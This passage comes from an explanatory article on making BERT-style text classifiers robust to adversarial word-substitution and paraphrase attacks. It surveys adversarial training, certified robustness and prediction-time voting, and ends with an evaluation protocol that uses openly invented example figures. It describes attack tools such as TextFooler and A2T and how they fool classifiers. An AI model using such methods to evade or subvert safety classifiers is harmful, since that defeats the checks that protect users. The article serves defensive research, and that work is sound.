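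Some of the gain may also be undesirable. Workers who checked SCPN's adversarial paraphrases judged that about a fifth had a different correct label from the original sentence. If a retrained classifier gives one of these paraphrases the same answer as the original, the test counts this as an improvement, although the classifier has become overstable.

### Why adding word-substitution attacks did not help

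Morris and colleagues tried the same repair with word substitutions and found that it did not make models significantly harder to fool than training on the original data alone. From all 9,595 training sentences in a collection of movie reviews, TextFooler produced 7,382 adversarial examples, and TFAdjusted, their version with stricter filters, produced 825. They added each set to a separate copy of the training data, fine-tuned BERT with five random seeds, and ran both attacks again on 1,000 test sentences. Training on TextFooler's examples slightly lowered ordinary accuracy, while training on TFAdjusted's slightly raised it.

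Morris and colleagues tested each retrained model by running a new search against it, which is probably the most important difference from the two earlier experiments. Ribeiro and colleagues applied a fixed list of rules, and Iyyer and colleagues used ten fixed templates. With a new search, if the model has learned to handle one substitution, the search can try another.

There are also too many possible substitutions to cover with examples. A text of N words with M substitutes for each word has (M + 1)^N − 1 edited versions, which is about 95 trillion for 20 words with four substitutes each. Morris and colleagues added at most one edited version per sentence from each attack. The stricter attack found an example for fewer than 9% of the sentences. TextFooler found many more, but its edits often change the meaning, so some of the added examples may have had wrong labels.

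Chance could explain some of the disagreement between papers. Alzantot and colleagues found no benefit from training on their genetic attack, while Jin and colleagues reported that training on TextFooler's examples made models more robust. Morris and colleagues saw large differences in robustness between random seeds, and even between epochs (passes through the training data) of the same model. They suggest that Jin and colleagues may have trained only one model on each dataset and happened to see an improvement.

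### Attacking the model as it learns

In one form of adversarial training, a developer can keep attacking the classifier during training instead of adding one fixed set of examples. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (Yoo and Qi, 2021) made this fast enough for BERT by using A2T, the attack that uses gradients to rank words. A2T took about 1 hour 40 minutes to attack 1,000 IMDB reviews, compared with 4 hours 48 minutes for TextFooler.

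They trained BERT for one epoch on the original texts and then for three more with adversarial examples. Before each of these three epochs, the program attacked the current model until it had enough new examples to equal 20% of the training set. Training then minimised

L(x) + α · L(x′),

where L is the model's error on a text, x is the original and x′ the adversarial version. Yoo and Qi set α to 1, which gives both errors equal weight. On IMDB, using more adversarial examples didn't make the model more robust.

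The table gives averages over three random seeds. "Stored examples" are 1,000 texts that TextFooler had already used to fool a normally trained BERT. To measure the attack success rates, Yoo and Qi ran each attack from scratch on the retrained models.

| Texts | A2T success, before → after | TextFooler success, before → after | Stored TextFooler examples labelled correctly after retraining | Ordinary accuracy, before → after |
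|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 42.9% → 12.7% | 85.0% → 66.0% | 94.0% | 94.0% → 94.5% |
| Movie review sentences | 20.9% → 13.2% | 91.6% → 90.6% | 57.6% | 85.4% → 85.6% |
| Yelp | 25.4% → 11.5% | 55.9% → 57.9% | 87.2% | 96.3% → 96.7% |
| SNLI | 53.3% → 15.6% | 97.5% → 92.2% | 42.0% | 90.3% → 90.2% |

The original model got all of the stored Yelp examples wrong, by design. The retrained model labelled 87.2% of them correctly, but a fresh TextFooler attack succeeded slightly more often than before. A developer who tested only on the stored examples would wrongly think the repair had nearly solved the problem. On movie review sentences, the retrained model labelled more than half of the stored examples correctly, but a fresh attack still succeeded on nine texts out of ten.

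A second model trained normally with a different seed would probably also get some of the stored examples right, so part of the improvement on them may not come from the repair. A fair comparison therefore needs such a model as a control.

A2T training did help against A2T, and on IMDB it also helped against attacks not used in training. The success rate of PSO, which takes its substitutes from a different source, fell from 43.8% to 16.5%. The poor results against TextFooler may be partly due to its loose filters, which let through invalid edits. A2T has stricter filters, but the model was trained on it, so its results don't measure how much a model would improve against other strictly filtered attacks.

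The quality of the substitutes matters too. When Yoo and Qi used BERT to suggest words that fit the context, training on the altered examples lowered accuracy on unaltered text for all four datasets, by 2.4 points on SNLI. They suspect that many of the substitutes changed the meaning.

### Training on unrealistic edits

Misspellings are quicker to generate than synonym substitutions because the program doesn't need to check grammar or meaning. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022), Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues tested whether training a classifier on misspellings also protects it against synonym substitutions. They generated the misspellings with DeepWordBug, which changes letters, as in "poorly" to "pKorly". It took 0.15 seconds per example, compared with 0.7 for TextFooler, which substitutes synonyms.

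They trained DistilBERT for one epoch on original texts and four on adversarial ones, generating a new example for each text in every epoch. The table shows accuracy on unedited texts and under attack.

| Texts | Trained on | Unedited | TextFooler | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie review sentences | Originals only | 83.7% | 5.5% | 12.2% |
| | DeepWordBug | 83.4% | 9.3% | 19.6% |
| | TextFooler | 80.5% | 17.7% | 27.5% |
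| Offensive tweets | Originals only | 81.0% | 11.6% | 18.5% |
| | DeepWordBug | 77.1% | 19.2% | 28.0% |
| | TextFooler | 78.5% | 43.2% | 45.0% |
| AG News | Originals only | 89.6% | 16.1% | 32.4% |
| | DeepWordBug | 89.8% | 17.3% | 39.9% |
| | TextFooler | 89.9% | 26.1% | 45.7% |

Misspellings helped in every case, but less than synonyms did, even after training for up to 20 epochs with four times as many misspelled examples. Ordinary accuracy fell by about 3 to 4 points in three of the six retrained models, though the researchers call the loss negligible.

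They suggest that TextFooler's examples help more because they are more spread out in the model's internal representation. On positive movie reviews, their measure of spread was 72% higher for TextFooler than for DeepWordBug. But the measure adds up the distances of all successful examples from their centre, so it also rises when an attack has more successes. It would need to be an average to support the explanation.

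The study counts TextFooler as realistic, but it really compares nonsense spellings with imperfect synonyms. A developer can apply this by training on edits similar to the ones expected in use. Training on TextFooler edits also protected against PWWS, another synonym attack, so the benefit can extend to a related method.

The gain against TextFooler on movie review sentences seems to contradict Morris and colleagues, who found no gain. Generating new examples in every epoch may explain the difference. The best model still misclassified more than four out of five attacked sentences.

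### Proving that no allowed substitution works

In certified robustness, the developer first lists the allowed substitutes for each word. A program then tries to prove that no combination of them changes the prediction, instead of searching for combinations that do.

The proof is easy for a classifier whose score is the sum of a contribution from each word. In this invented example, the review is "A gripping film", and a score above 0 means "positive". The word "a" contributes nothing and has no substitutes.

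| Original word | Contributions of the allowed words | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| gripping | gripping 0.9, exciting 0.7, riveting 0.3 | 0.3 |
| film | film 0.4, picture 0.1, movie −0.2 | −0.2 |

The lowest possible total is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, which is above 0, so all nine versions of the review are positive, and the program didn't have to test them individually. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) allows substitutions that give IMDB reviews a median of 10³¹ versions, too many to test one by one.

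A neural network has no fixed contributions to add up, so Jia and colleagues use interval bound propagation, which works in three steps:

1. For each position in the text, find the lowest and highest value of every number in the vectors of the allowed words.
2. For each calculation in the network, work out the lowest and highest result that these ranges permit, and pass the new range on to the next calculation.
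3. Check the range of the final score. If even its worst value gives the correct label, no allowed combination can change the prediction.

The ranges can be wider than necessary. Suppose a word and its only substitute have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the score is the sum of the two numbers minus 0.5. Both words score 0.5, so the prediction is safe. But each number ranges from 0 to 1, so the program must also allow for (0, 0), which scores −0.5 although no word has that vector. It fails to prove a prediction that is in fact safe. Jia and colleagues reduce this problem by making the bound part of the training objective:

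(1 − κ) · ordinary error + κ · upper bound on the worst-case error,

where κ is the weight of the bound. The network then learns word vectors and weights that keep the ranges narrow.

One experiment compared three ways of training a convolutional network on IMDB reviews. Each word had up to eight substitutes, taken from the same kind of synonym embeddings that TextFooler uses.

| Training | Accuracy after a genetic attack | Reviews proved correct for every allowed edit |
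|---|---|---|
| Normal | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| With four randomly edited copies of each review | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| With the bound | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The true share of reviews that stay correctly classified under every allowed edit lies between the two figures in each row. For the network trained with the bound, the figures are less than a percentage point apart. The proofs took 5 seconds for 1,000 reviews, while the genetic attack took over 3 hours. Training with the bound lowered ordinary accuracy from 89% to 81% and made each epoch take two to four times as long.

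On SNLI, where the attack could edit only one short sentence, random copies did nearly as well as the bound. After the attack, a simple network was 68.5% accurate with random copies and 75.0% accurate with the bound. Data augmentation is much more useful when there are fewer edits to cover.

### Voting over altered copies

Interval bounds don't work for BERT. According to *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022), they grow exponentially with the number of layers and become too loose to prove anything. Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, take a different approach that needs only the classifier's outputs. Their program makes many copies of the input, randomly replaces words in each, and returns the label that most copies receive. (The random replacement that Chen and colleagues tested as a training method comes from this work.)

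The guarantee depends on how much the random copies can change when an attacker edits the input. Suppose a review has three words with synonyms, and the program replaces each with a random word from a pool. If swapping a word for its synonym leaves 90% of its pool the same, one swap can affect at most 10% of the copies. Three swaps can affect at most 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. If 85% of the copies of the original are labelled positive, at least 58% must still be positive after the attack, so the majority can't change. The program estimates the 85% from a sample, so the guarantee holds only with high probability.

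Keeping the overlap high requires large pools, which contain worse synonyms. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* reports that SAFER's pools connect many unrelated words and that SAFER gained some robustness only when its ordinary accuracy fell from 96% to 82%. The paper's own method proved 76.45% of IMDB reviews safe and 90.58% of Yelp reviews, about 7 points more than the next best method on each.

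### What the guarantee covers

Both kinds of proof cover only the substitutes on the list. If the list for "film" contains "movie" but not "flick", the proof does not cover "flick". Neither proof covers adding, removing or reordering words, such as changing "Excellent film" to "What an excellent film". To cover free paraphrase, a developer would need to describe every sentence with the same meaning in a form the program can bound. Nobody can write such a description, because paraphrases vary in length and word order, and whether two sentences mean the same thing is a matter of judgement.

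The proof also doesn't establish that the substitutes are valid. Replacing "bad" with "terrible" is harmless in a sentiment task, but if the list lets "bad" replace "good", the program will prove that the classifier's prediction stays the same when it should change. Developers should therefore have people check the list, and should report the proved accuracy together with the results of a test for overstability.

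### Repairs at prediction time

Some repairs require no retraining because they change only how incoming texts are processed. The easiest is to standardise the wording, which adds very little computation. If "colour" causes errors, a program can replace it with "color" before the text reaches the classifier. Texts that differ only in this spelling then always get the same label.

This works for a short list of safe pairs but not for synonyms in general. Jia and colleagues considered treating all neighbouring words as the same word. But a neighbour of a neighbour then also counts as the same word, so 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary fell into one group, which included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

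A developer can also generate several paraphrases of the input, classify each, and take a majority vote or average the confidence scores. This extends SAFER's idea to freer rewording, but without a guarantee. The benefit depends on how often the classifier is wrong across different wordings of the same text. The table assumes five wordings chosen independently.

| Share of wordings the classifier gets wrong | Chance of an error with one wording | Chance of an error with a vote of five |
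|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 20% | 5.8% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 80% | 94.2% |

Voting is a good repair for occasional errors caused by odd wording, because it corrects mistakes on texts that the classifier usually gets right. It makes results worse on texts that the classifier usually gets wrong.

With five paraphrases, the classifier runs five times per text instead of once, and the paraphraser must run too. If the classifier is small, paraphrasing will probably take more compute than classification. The paraphraser can also introduce errors. If it drops "not" from most of its rewrites, the vote will return the wrong label.

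### Repairing a prompted classifier

The retraining experiments above used fastText, LSTMs, convolutional networks and members of the BERT family, all designs from 2019 or earlier, so they can't show how much a current large language model would gain from retraining. A developer who uses a commercial model through a prompt may not be able to retrain it, but can still standardise the input, change the instruction or take a vote across several outputs.

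Changing the instruction may not be enough, since a warning about negation didn't help GPT-5. Voting across paraphrases needs only the labels, so it works with any prompted classifier, but the developer pays for every query. With five paraphrases, each input takes six queries instead of one, because one query writes the paraphrases and five classify them.

Before doing this, the developer should check how many label changes come from random variation between runs. If the same text often gets different labels, running it five times unchanged may help as much as running five paraphrases, without the risk of changing the meaning. If the labels are stable on repeated runs but change with the wording, paraphrases are worth trying. Some prompted classifiers may need little repair, since most models that Romanou and colleagues tested lost hardly any accuracy on paraphrased questions.

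### A protocol for judging a repair

The experiments above suggest a test that a repair should pass before a developer relies on it.

1. **Set aside some edits before the repair.** Keep a few rules or sentence templates out of the training data. Choose ones that differ in kind from the rest, since a classifier trained on *film → movie* has already seen most of what it needs for *movie → film*.
2. **Train a control.** Retrain the classifier without the repair, using the same seeds and the same amount of training. Compare the repaired classifier with this control, not with the original model that the attack was aimed at.
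3. **Attack the repaired classifier afresh.** Use the same filters and number of queries as before, and add a second attack that played no part in the training. For a repair at prediction time, attack the whole system, including the paraphraser.
4. **Check the successful edits again**, because the share of invalid ones may have risen.
5. **Test label-changing edits.** Use reversals and contrast sets to see whether the classifier now keeps its answer when it should change it.
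6. **Measure ordinary accuracy**, preferably on texts from a second source as well. Yoo and Qi, for example, tested classifiers trained on IMDB on Yelp reviews.
7. **Repeat everything with at least five seeds** and report the range as well as the average.

The results below are invented. A developer has retrained a sentiment classifier on 12 rules and kept 4 others for testing.

| Measure (invented numbers) | Control: average (range over five seeds) | Repaired: average (range over five seeds) |
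|---|---|---|
| Flip rate, the 12 rules used in training | 12% (10–14%) | 2% (1–3%) |
| Flip rate, the 4 unseen rules | 11% (9–13%) | 9% (7–12%) |
| Success rate of a fresh attack | 70% (64–75%) | 68% (61–74%) |
| Old answer kept after a label-changing edit | 15% (13–17%) | 22% (19–25%) |
| Ordinary accuracy | 90.1% (89.7–90.5%) | 90.0% (89.5–90.4%) |

The repair looks like a complete success only if the first and last rows are read alone. The second and third rows show little or no benefit beyond the 12 rules, because the ranges overlap almost entirely. The fourth shows that the classifier now misses more changes of meaning. The developer could still use the repair if the 12 edits are common among users and reversals are rare. Otherwise, it would be better to add label-changing edits, with their new labels, to the training data and run the test again.
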